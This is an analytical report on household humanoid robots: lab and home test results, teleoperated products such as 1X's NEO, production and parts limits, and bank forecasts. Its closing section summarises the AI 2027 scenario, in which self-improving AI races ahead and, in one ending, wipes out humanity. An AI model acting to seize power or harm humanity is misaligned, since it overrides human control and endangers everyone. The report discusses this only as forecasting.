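Epoch AI rated 14 tasks on a five-level scale:

- **Early research stage:** only fragments of the task have worked.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** most of the necessary skills work reasonably well in controlled settings.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or role.
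- **Production deployment:** robots do it commercially, with proven value.

Each rating is for the best robot at that task, so no single machine has all the abilities in this table.

| Task | Rating | Evidence | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick warehouse items of varying weight and fragility | Production | Over 99% reliable | Close to human |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Real customers, in small areas | About 7 km/h for wheeled robots |
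| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | Usually 5 times slower than a person for towels, at least 10 times for jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Worked in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try | Slow, with videos sped up by as much as 10 times |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots have loaded dishwashers and wiped surfaces, but none has done the whole job | 40% slower to more than 4 times slower |
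| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits | Robots have carried bags, but not closed them | About 10 times slower |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Single skills, such as grilling meat | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich |

Robots do much better when there is less variety. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, at a 99.4% success rate. The company's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten businesses in three months. A family's laundry, with its inside-out T-shirts and tangled jeans, is much harder to fold.

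Cooking is the chore that robots are furthest from doing in daily life, because a robot would have to follow a long plan in an unfamiliar kitchen and get the timing right. It can't correct overcooked pasta by trying again, as it can with a badly folded towel. Speed matters less for most other chores. A robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner time, as long as nobody has to watch it.

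Parts of Epoch AI's assessment are already out of date, because it covers Physical Intelligence's work only up to the π0.6 model. Epoch AI found no robot that could take a bag out of an indoor bin, and people had peeled and cut the ingredients for the most capable cooking robot it described. In April 2026, a later model, π0.7, replaced the bag in a bin, peeled vegetables and sliced a courgette. These tasks fill some of the gaps, but they don't amount to making a meal.

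### Figure's 30 rented homes

In a September test, Figure had robots running its new Helix 2.5 model tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, posted four hours of video (Adcock, 2026). The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

Figure called the test "zero-shot", which can be misleading. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained it on the three chores elsewhere. The test is good evidence that a robot can do a familiar chore in an unfamiliar home, but it doesn't show whether the same robot could learn a new chore there, such as loading the dishwasher.

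An attempt counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys and no person had to intervene for safety. With 420 attempts, the margin of error is about five percentage points, and probably somewhat more because the robot made many attempts in each home.

智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes the video, in which the robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half. When it failed to grasp the last object, it tried again from a different angle. It took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

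Figure also tested a version of the model without pretraining on Index, its collection of recordings of people doing everyday things, and that version succeeded only 9% of the time. The comparison shows that pretraining matters a great deal, but it probably exaggerates the value of Index, because the version without pretraining started from random numbers. Developers normally start from a model that has already learned from text and images, as Figure did for the previous Helix.

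According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 did as well in unfamiliar homes as the previous model did at a single site where Figure had collected data first, and it needed half as much data to adapt to the chores. This comparison matters more for a product because a company couldn't sell many robots if it had to send engineers to record every customer's bedroom.

Rodney Brooks gave 2026 as the earliest date for a laboratory robot that could get around "almost any American home". That date now looks about right, although thirty rented homes in one region don't represent nearly all American homes.

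Figure chose chores with soft or sturdy objects, such as towels, which the robot can drop with only a few seconds' delay. The 56% therefore probably overstates how well it would manage in a kitchen, where a dropped glass leaves a floor that is dangerous for a child.

### How small errors add up

A robot can often fail at a long chore even if it is fairly reliable at every step. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the robot completes a chore of n steps with probability pⁿ.

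| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, a 20-step chore that it does every evening would still go wrong more than once a week. To complete the chore nine times out of ten, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

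The formula can also be used to estimate the success rate for each step from the rate for a whole chore. If Figure's robot put away 14 toys at its average success rate of 56%, it handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time, though its rate for this chore may have been higher or lower. A robot that succeeds in 96% of its grasps would look almost flawless in a demonstration of one grasp, so buyers can learn little from short videos about how well it completes whole chores.

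Recovering from errors can matter more than avoiding them. Suppose a robot gets each step right 95% of the time, always notices a failure and can try once more with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the 20-step chore succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. This is why the second grasp in Figure's video is encouraging. But a second attempt won't help if the robot has broken the plate, or if it wrongly registers the step as a success.

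Robot failures in real homes are correlated. A robot that works poorly in dark rooms may fail at nearly everything in one house and almost nothing in the next. For the same average error per step, this raises the share of chores that succeed but concentrates the failures in a few households. A maker could truthfully advertise a 90% success rate even if the robot were useless in one home in ten.

### Do robots lack data or touch?

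Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but nobody had kept a similar record of how hands move. The roboticist Ken Goldberg argues that this shortage of data is robotics' main problem, and many developers agree that the shortage exists. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) calls it a chicken-and-egg problem, because people won't buy a robot until it is useful, and it can't become useful without data from robots that people use. Self-driving cars avoided this problem because people bought and drove cars that had no autonomy.

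One way to collect training data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while it records the images and movements. The data is precise but slow to collect. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), a model that had learned from video still received 20 teleoperated demonstrations of each task before its real-world tests. Even so, some collections are now large. *MM-ABC* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, or over 11 years of continuous recording.

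Video of people is much easier to collect because it doesn't require a robot. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure decided to spend $1 billion in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. According to 腾讯科技, Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock, Index would match Xiaomi's 100,000 hours in two days. But an hour of video is less useful for training a robot than an hour of teleoperation, because it doesn't record the robot's own movements or how hard the person's fingers pressed.

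Simulation is even cheaper, and some developers train robots on huge numbers of simulated attempts. But Epoch AI notes that navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably than object-handling skills do.

Variety in training data seems to matter as much as quantity. Ai and colleagues retrained π0.7 without the 20% of its data that covered the most diverse tasks, and it did much worse on new tasks. Removing a random 20% hurt performance far less. A million more hours of towel-folding data would probably help less than a smaller collection covering many kinds of homes and chores.

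Brooks objects instead that robots lack touch and dexterity, and that more video can't supply a sense that cameras don't record. The evidence is mixed. π0.7 relies on cameras and joint positions, and its robots have simple two-fingered grippers, yet it folds shirts and makes espresso. So robots need touch for fewer chores than one might expect. But robots do much worse at precise work. When Physical Intelligence tried a set of especially difficult tasks, including turning a key in a lock, its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average, according to Epoch AI. Turning the key took them about five times as long as it takes a person.

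At least one developer seems to agree with Brooks about the hardware. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes new hands for 1X's NEO humanoid that sense touch and control how hard they grip. They can also get wet, which is essential for washing up. Vargas adds that the robot still needs reliable autonomy to use them.

The objection about data is weaker than it was a year ago, because Figure and Physical Intelligence have both shown that broad training helps robots in unfamiliar homes. The objection about touch has hardly been tested, since beds and towels tolerate clumsy handling. A robot that can empty dishwashers full of wine glasses in 30 strangers' kitchens would be a convincing answer.

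### NEO and its rivals

NEO is the best-known humanoid that an ordinary household can order. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) gives its height as 168 cm and its weight as 30 kg. The low weight makes it less dangerous near children and pets. It runs for about four hours on a charge.

1X's NEO is supposed to open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the start (The Robot Report). For harder chores, the owner books a time and a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset operates the robot. Each session provides training data. 1X has not specified which functions will be fully autonomous, according to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

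Early tests depended heavily on these operators. Компьютерра reports that NEO loaded forks into a dishwasher, folded a sweater and fetched water for a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, but a person controlled it throughout. When the hosts of a *New York Times* podcast tried it, the robot failed to pick something up from the floor and had trouble keeping its balance.

1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said openly that early buyers must accept that an employee will see them and their home through the robot's cameras. Operators connect only with permission and at the agreed time, and a ring on the robot's head lights up while they are connected. Owners can also blur people's faces and put rooms off limits. Evans (2025), a technology analyst, called NEO an extreme example of the Catch-22 in which a company needs data to make the product and the product to get data.

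1X's target for delivering its household robot NEO to private US customers is the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected NEO to reach American homes only towards the end of the year. The company's new California factory can build 10,000 robots in its first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. The evidence about NEO so far comes mostly from demonstrations and journalists' visits, and nobody has shown how it performs after six months with a paying family.

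The price could be worth paying if the robot works. Epoch AI puts the average cost of a professional cleaner in the United States at $175 a visit, so a month of NEO costs less than three visits. Epoch AI also estimates that there would be a large market for a robot at around $20,000 if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. But if every hour of chores takes an hour of an operator's time, the customer is in effect hiring a slow remote cleaner with very expensive equipment, and 1X has to pay the cleaner's wages.

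NEO's rivals differ widely in price. Epoch AI lists Figure's humanoid at $130,000 and Galaxea's R1 Lite at $40,000. Unitree's G1 costs $13,500, but when another company demonstrated it watering plants, it poured some of the water onto the leaves and the floor. OODA Loop mentions a household robot that SwitchBot announced in early 2026, which is supposed to be the cheapest of its kind.

A robot that does only one chore may be useful sooner. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot from Weave Robotics ran autonomously 92% of the time at a commercial cleaner's, so it needed about five minutes of human help per hour. At that rate, one remote worker could look after perhaps ten robots, as long as they didn't all need help at once. Weave's robots also fold laundry in customers' homes, where remote specialists step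 in too.

Other companies may soon find it easier to build such machines. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting developers adapt its models to their own robots over the internet. The same month, Dream Labs released a model, priced from $3 an hour, for controlling two-armed robots that are new to it.

### Dates for capable home robots

The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026), a briefing from late November, argues that humanoids will arrive sooner than readers think and may go into homes first. A year earlier, an MIT Technology Review session with Brooks described home humanoids as "not ready for deployment". Both could be right, because a robot can be on sale for years before it works well without an operator.

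Humanoids could reach homes before factories, even though robots do best in controlled places, because factories already have specialised machines that are faster than any humanoid. In a home, a robot has to fit through doors and use things designed for people, and speed matters less if it works while the residents are out.

NEO is slightly too expensive to count towards Metaculus' question about cheap robots that learn from video, which requires a price under $20,000. The site lists the continuing need for teleoperation in complex tasks as one reason to doubt that such a robot will be on sale before 2030. The forecasters' date of mid-2032 for robots that can do various chores is more relevant to daily life, as is Adam Jonas's estimate, which points to the mid-2030s.

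The results from 2026 make the earlier of those dates more believable. Figure has to cut its failure rate on tidying and towels from 44% to below 10%, which seems achievable before 2030 if recent progress continues. A robot that also cleans the kitchen has to be just as reliable with wet and breakable things, and mid-2032 seems a reasonable, if slightly optimistic, date for that. Cooking unfamiliar recipes will probably take longer.

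Some effects on households will come much earlier. A remotely operated robot lets a stranger see inside the home, including the bedroom, from the day it is delivered, even if it takes years to learn household chores.

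## How many robots could be built and sold by the 2030s?

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and forecasts for 2030 mostly fall between 500,000 and 1.2 million. Factories could probably build more if enough people wanted them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030.

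### Counting humanoids

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025. Denain and Rivière estimated production at 16,000. The market research firm IDC put shipments at nearly 18,000 (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*).

Different definitions explain some of the gap between the IFR and IDC counts. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that the IFR counts a robot as humanoid if it looks human-like and operates autonomously in places designed for people, even if it has no legs. The IFR leaves out consumer and military models and classifies medical robots separately. IDC's count appears to include machines that are only partly human-like.

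Few households bought a humanoid in 2025, so leaving out consumer models can't explain a difference of 11,000. The requirement to operate autonomously may matter more, since a robot that someone steers around a stage by remote control might not meet it. The IFR was also collecting humanoid figures for the first time, from suppliers and national associations, and may have missed some sales.

Counts for the first half of 2026 differ just as much. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000 worldwide, and IDC gives nearly 25,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a lower worldwide count of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and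 Zhang, 2026) reports that another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. Both Chinese bodies have an interest in making the industry look large, though they may also be counting small, cheap models that the research firms leave out.

Research firms disagree even about individual companies. Counterpoint Research credits Unitree, one of the two largest makers, with more than 7,000 humanoids in those six months, while IDC credits it with roughly 5,000.

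All the counts show rapid growth, but IDC's figures show that it slowed. IDC's 432% year-on-year increase for the first half of 2026 implies shipments of about 4,700 in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 13,300 for the second half. Shipments therefore nearly tripled between the two halves of 2025, then slightly less than doubled in the first half of 2026. Customers had also ordered more than 35,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, about twice as many as makers shipped that year, so part of the surge in 2026 probably came from filling earlier orders.

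### Who makes them and who buys them

Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers bought about 78%, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Chinese companies must therefore have sold at least 17% of the total, or about 4,000 robots, to customers abroad. Companies outside China shipped only about 1,200. 1X plans to build 10,000 robots in its California factory's first year, about four times as many as all non-Chinese companies together would ship in a year at their first-half pace.

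Most buyers don't yet want a humanoid for its labour. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports IDC's finding that 69% of humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to research and education, performances, and government data-collection centres, where robots produce recordings for training AI. Counterpoint Research similarly puts entertainment, data production and research at more than 60%. It attributes 19% to service and guidance, such as greeting customers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. The manufacturing and warehouse shares together come to only about 4,000 robots worldwide, and many of those are in pilot projects.

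Smart Analytics Global disagrees, estimating that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. "Commercial" might include a robot that a company rents out to dance at shopping centres, which Counterpoint Research would count as entertainment. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were testing single- or double-digit numbers of humanoids at their plants, which fits the lower figures better.

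But demand for other uses is growing quickly. In IDC's data, research, performance and data collection fell from 83.8% of shipments in 2025 to 69% in the first half of 2026. That means shipments for all other uses rose from about 2,900 robots in 2025 to about 7,700 in the next six months.

The first humanoids to reach homes in noticeable numbers are built for children's education and companionship, not housework. IDC found that Chinese companies had begun selling these small, cheap robots online. Regulators who wait for robots that can do housework could miss humanoids that spend hours talking to children.

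Humanoids are still a tiny part of robotics. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots for jobs such as transport and cleaning (IFR, 2026). The IFR's own count of 7,000 humanoids is less than 1% of those two figures combined.

### How much depends on the doubling time

Denain and Rivière estimate production in 2025 and the recent growth rate for five kinds of robot.

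| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly robot vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

They consider the quadruped trend more reliable than the humanoid one. Companies buy quadrupeds for inspection and security, and Chinese makers have cut prices to about $1,600 for the simplest models, more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics. The humanoid trend started from a few hundred robots a year, and doubling that number is much easier than doubling half a million.

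If production starts at N₀ a year and doubles every d months, then after t years it is

N = N₀ × 2^(12t/d)

Because growth compounds, a small change in the doubling time has a large effect on the projected number of robots. The table projects growth from 2025 to 2031 at different doubling times, starting from either Epoch AI's production estimate or the IFR's sales count.

| Doubling time | Annual production in 2031, from 16,000 | From 7,000 |
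| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 65.5 million | 28.7 million |
| 9 months | 4.1 million | 1.8 million |
| 12 months | 1.0 million | 450,000 |
| 18 months | 256,000 | 112,000 |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would approach today's output of motor vehicles by 2031. If it doubled every nine months instead, output by then would be one-sixteenth as large. The dispute over whether companies sold 7,000 or 16,000 humanoids in 2025 matters much less, because growing from the lower figure to the higher one would take only about seven months at the recent pace.

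The figure of 65 million is not a forecast. Denain and Rivière get about 75 million when they continue the trend, but they call that number speculative because laboratories and stage shows can't use tens of millions of humanoids. Growth will have to come from buyers who want the robots to do work.

### Learning from wartime production

Denain and Rivière estimated how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. They looked at earlier shocks that made governments or armies want far more of a complicated product. Their table gives each product's annual multiplier, which is the number of units factories made in a year divided by the number they made the year before. The last column here divides the multiplier after the shock by the one before it.

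| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small military drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

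The study uses an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2, taken from the most comparable cases. Quadruped production doubles every 10 months, which gives an annual multiplier of 2^(12/10), or about 2.3. A shock would raise this multiplier to between 3.2 and 5.1, so production would double every five to seven months, close to the study's own range of five to eight.

The range leaves out the largest and smallest accelerations. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing, and even with generous government funding the industry took four years to build. The drone figure covers the whole world, so it probably understates growth in Ukraine, where small workshops expanded to more than 2 million drones a year.

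A robot that could replace manual workers would create a much larger market than fighter planes did, and investors would have a strong reason to pay to fix anything that slowed production. But unlike wartime governments, they couldn't order a car company to stop making cars.

### Factories and gears

Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a humanoid factory in China could take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it would take at least two years. Converting an existing car plant is faster there. Ford, for example, converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

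By one estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Construction would take about 40,000 workers, and running the plants would take another 40,000 to 120,000. Car companies already operate on that scale.

The estimate of factory space relies on a level of output that has not yet been reached. It is based on a plant belonging to Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, which has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume that the plant will reach 60% of the target, but it currently makes only 150 to 500 a year. At 500 a year, making 10 million humanoids would take nearly 13 times as much space as they estimate. Their figure is still reasonable for a mature factory, because car plants make about as many vehicles per square foot as the estimate assumes for robots.

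The part that most limits robot production is the reducer, a gear mechanism that trades speed for force. Electric motors spin fast but produce little turning force, so a small motor needs a reducer to lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers, in joints such as the hips, knees and wrists.

The number of robots that can be built each year is limited by the world's annual supply of each part, divided by the number each robot needs. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a basic humanoid needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 robots. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, and the robot needs four, which gives the same limit. Building more than 500,000 would therefore require a larger supply of both. There are enough strain wave gears, a compact kind used in wrists and fingers, for about a million robots.

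The true ceiling is lower today, because the calculation counts every reducer in the world, including those that go into industrial arms. But 500,000 humanoids is about 30 times the number produced in 2025, so the supply of reducers isn't limiting production yet.

Household robots could reach the limit sooner because of their hands. The basic humanoid in this calculation has hands with limited dexterity, while the current version of Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand. Denain and Rivière think such designs could multiply the number of reducers per robot by three or more. If the number tripled and all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, the limit would fall to a little over 200,000 robots. Simple grippers would avoid the problem, and Physical Intelligence's results suggest that robots with such grippers can do more chores than engineers once expected.

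Suppliers can increase production. Reducers need to be accurate to micrometres, but factories can make them without the clean rooms that computer chips require, and Chinese companies are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think it is reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. That would be enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year.

Other parts would then start to limit production. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position, are enough for about 1.25 million humanoids, and supplies of planetary roller screws are enough for 1.5 million. These estimates are probably too low, because public data on such parts are scarce. Supplies of cameras and batteries would not limit production.

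### If demand jumped at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière assume that production of humanoid robots reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the demand shock comes. If production then accelerated for three years as it did in wartime, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. They lower this estimate after accounting for factories and parts, since companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity.

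According to one analysis, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simple hands. For quadrupeds, which are easier to make, the central estimate is 8 to 15 million a year. These are end-of-year production rates, so the number made during 2030 would be lower.

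The assumption about demand is much bolder than the assumptions about factories, because it requires robots that can do most manual jobs within about a year. In the best published test in unfamiliar homes, robots had a 56% success rate on three chores. If useful household robots arrive around 2032, the same three-year expansion would end around 2035, though it would start from a larger industry with better supplies of parts.

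Production limits would probably delay the spread of household robots by a few years after they start to work well. Even at 10 million robots a year, supplying one to each of the roughly 130 million households in the United States would take 13 years if no other country bought any.

### Forecasts for 2030

Market researchers and banks expect shipments to grow much more slowly than they have recently. The table shows how quickly shipments would have to double to match each forecast.

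| Forecaster | Starting figure | 2030 | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 in 2026 | 500,000 | 16 months |
| IDC | 18,000 in 2025 | more than 750,000 | 11 months |
| Goldman Sachs | 75,000 in 2026 | 890,000 | 13 months |
| Bank of America | 90,000 in 2026 | 1.2 million | 13 months |

The starting figures for 2026 are themselves forecasts. IDC puts shipments in the first half of the year at 25,000. Companies would have to ship another 65,000 in the second half, 2.6 times as many, to reach Bank of America's full-year forecast of 90,000. Shipments would have to double between the two halves, roughly as they did before, to reach Goldman Sachs's 75,000. Counterpoint Research is more cautious and expects just over 50,000 for the year.

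All the forecasts for 2030 except Smart Analytics Global's are above the present ceiling of 500,000, so they would require more reducers. The minimum expansion that Denain and Rivière expect would supply enough, without the wartime expansion they also describe. The main uncertainty is whether enough businesses will find the robots worth buying.

### Why the banks keep raising their numbers

Goldman Sachs (2024) forecast that companies would ship 1.4 million humanoids in 2035, four times its estimate of a year earlier, and raised its estimate of the market from $6 billion to $38 billion. The bank said that AI progress and investment had both been faster than it expected. According to Drives & Controls, it also expected robot makers to become profitable much sooner, because the cost of materials had fallen by about 40% rather than the 15–20% its analysts had expected.

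The bank kept the figure of 1.4 million through 2025 and into the summer of 2026. 中财网's *高盛：AI下一主线从算力转向人形机器人* (2026) reports that in early August the bank expected 76,000 shipments in 2027 and 502,000 in 2032. Goldman's analysts found that factories and warehouses were mostly still running trials. Most people they spoke to in the industry expected commercial growth to begin between 2027 and 2029, after developers had collected tens of millions of hours of good data.

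Later that month another Goldman analyst, Eric Sheridan, raised the forecasts, as 龙 reports in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. The 2030 forecast rose from 256,000 robots to 890,000, a level the old forecast would not have reached until late 2033. The 2035 forecast rose from 1.4 million to 6.5 million, worth about $138 billion. That is about $21,000 a robot, compared with $27,000 in the 2024 forecast and an average of just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026.

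Sheridan expects warehouses, led by Amazon and Walmart, to buy humanoids first and carmakers to follow. In a Goldman survey, about 40% of executives expected general-purpose robots to automate at least a tenth of their workflows within three to five years. That shows interest, but not a commitment to buy.

Morgan Stanley has revised its near-term forecast even faster. In January 2026 it expected 14,000 humanoids to ship in China that year. It later doubled the figure to 28,000 and in June raised it to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). IDC counted more than 19,000 shipped in China by the end of June, already above Morgan Stanley's January forecast for the whole year. IDC has also raised its own forecast. In April, its *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast just over 510,000 for 2030, about a third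 lower than its September figure.

If forecasters use all their evidence, their revisions should be hard to predict and sometimes downward. A long run of increases suggests that the banks were too cautious about shipments, as expert panels were about AI software, though the banks may also have been following the industry's optimism. The shipments that exceeded the forecasts went mainly to laboratories, stages and data centres, so they are weak evidence that customers will buy humanoids as workers.

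Banks also have a commercial interest in these forecasts, because they earn money when clients trade robotics shares or when robot makers raise capital. Goldman Sachs warned investors in its January 2024 report that a possible conflict of interest could affect the report's objectivity. Such warnings are routine, but Sheridan's report also gave clients a list of companies that stood to benefit from AI in robots. Even if its analysts are honest, a bank can give more attention to the subjects its clients want to trade.

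### One robot for every 700 people

The banks' largest forecasts are for later decades, and they are for robots in use rather than annual shipments. Morgan Stanley expects about 13 million humanoids in use by 2035 and more than 1 billion by 2050. *Physical AI, part 2* (Huskey and Cook, 2026) reports that Bank of America expects up to 3 billion by 2060, which would be more humanoids per person than there are cars per person.

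Thirteen million humanoids would be about one for every 700 people in the world. Manufacturers already make more robot vacuum cleaners than that every year. The number is consistent with other forecasts for the mid-2030s. Goldman's old forecast adds up to about 5 million humanoids shipped by the end of 2035, and its new one to about 19 million, assuming steady percentage growth between the years for which it published figures. Some of those robots would have worn out by then.

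To go from 13 million humanoids in 2035 to the forecast 1 billion in 2050, manufacturers would have to add an average of 66 million a year, even if none wore out. If each robot lasted ten years, maintaining a billion would take 100 million new ones a year, slightly more than the world's current output of motor vehicles. Maintaining Bank of America's 3 billion would take 300 million a year. These totals are physically possible, but data from 2026 can't show whether people will want that many robots.

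Morgan Stanley expects about 80 million humanoids in homes by 2050, roughly 8% of its forecast total. The world already has more than 2 billion households, so at most one in 25 would have one. If the share were also 8% in 2035, about a million humanoids would be in homes worldwide. The number doing housework may be lower, because Goldman Sachs and Bank of America both expect businesses to buy first. Cheap companion robots could easily push the total in homes higher, since they don't need strong arms or dexterous hands.

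## What could make the spread faster or slower than forecast?

AI could spread much faster than the panels expect if AI systems take over AI research and then help build robots. It could also spread more slowly, because organisations, safety requirements and habits can delay the adoption of a technology for decades after it works. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI had sped up research at one leading company, but very little evidence that daily life was changing faster as a result.

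### AI that builds better AI

The best-known version of the fast account is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI systems to do AI research. By early 2026 these systems make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027 a better model triples the pace. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March, a superhuman AI researcher by August, and an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task by December.

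The dates are close together because each AI system helps build the next. For every step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then shortened that time to account for the speed-up they expected from AI. In the scenario, superintelligent AI directs the construction of robot factories after 2027, and by 2030 machines do much of the economy's physical work. People keep control of the AI in one of the scenario's two endings, and in the other the AI wipes out humanity in 2030.

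In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, but the team's median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median because the small probabilities of many later years add up.

The AI Futures Project team has revised its dates several times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%. It also reported that the scenario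 had predicted China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened, and that the largest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

The forecasts changed most in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

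All these recent dates are forecasts of what will be technically feasible if nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a government can't use them to predict what would happen under strict regulation.

### Robots that build robots

The scenario's robot factories depend on a further argument, which Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes in detail in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, so factories could produce their own workers. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. An automated economy could put most of its output into more factories and robots.

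To estimate how fast it could grow, Binder used government tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. In its simplest form, steady growth in such a model has to satisfy

x = Ax + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output. For each unit of output, A gives the materials and parts that industries use up, and B gives the machines and buildings they need. The growth rate g is highest when nothing is left for consumers. Binder found that an economy using 2017 American production methods could double its output about once a year if machines did all the work, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

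Growth would be slower at first, because hardly any automated factories exist. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in two more, while robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years. But these periods begin when AGI arrives, and Binder thinks nobody knows whether that will be in 2030 or 2050. An industrial explosion by 2030 therefore follows from the argument only if something like the *AI 2027* timetable is also right.

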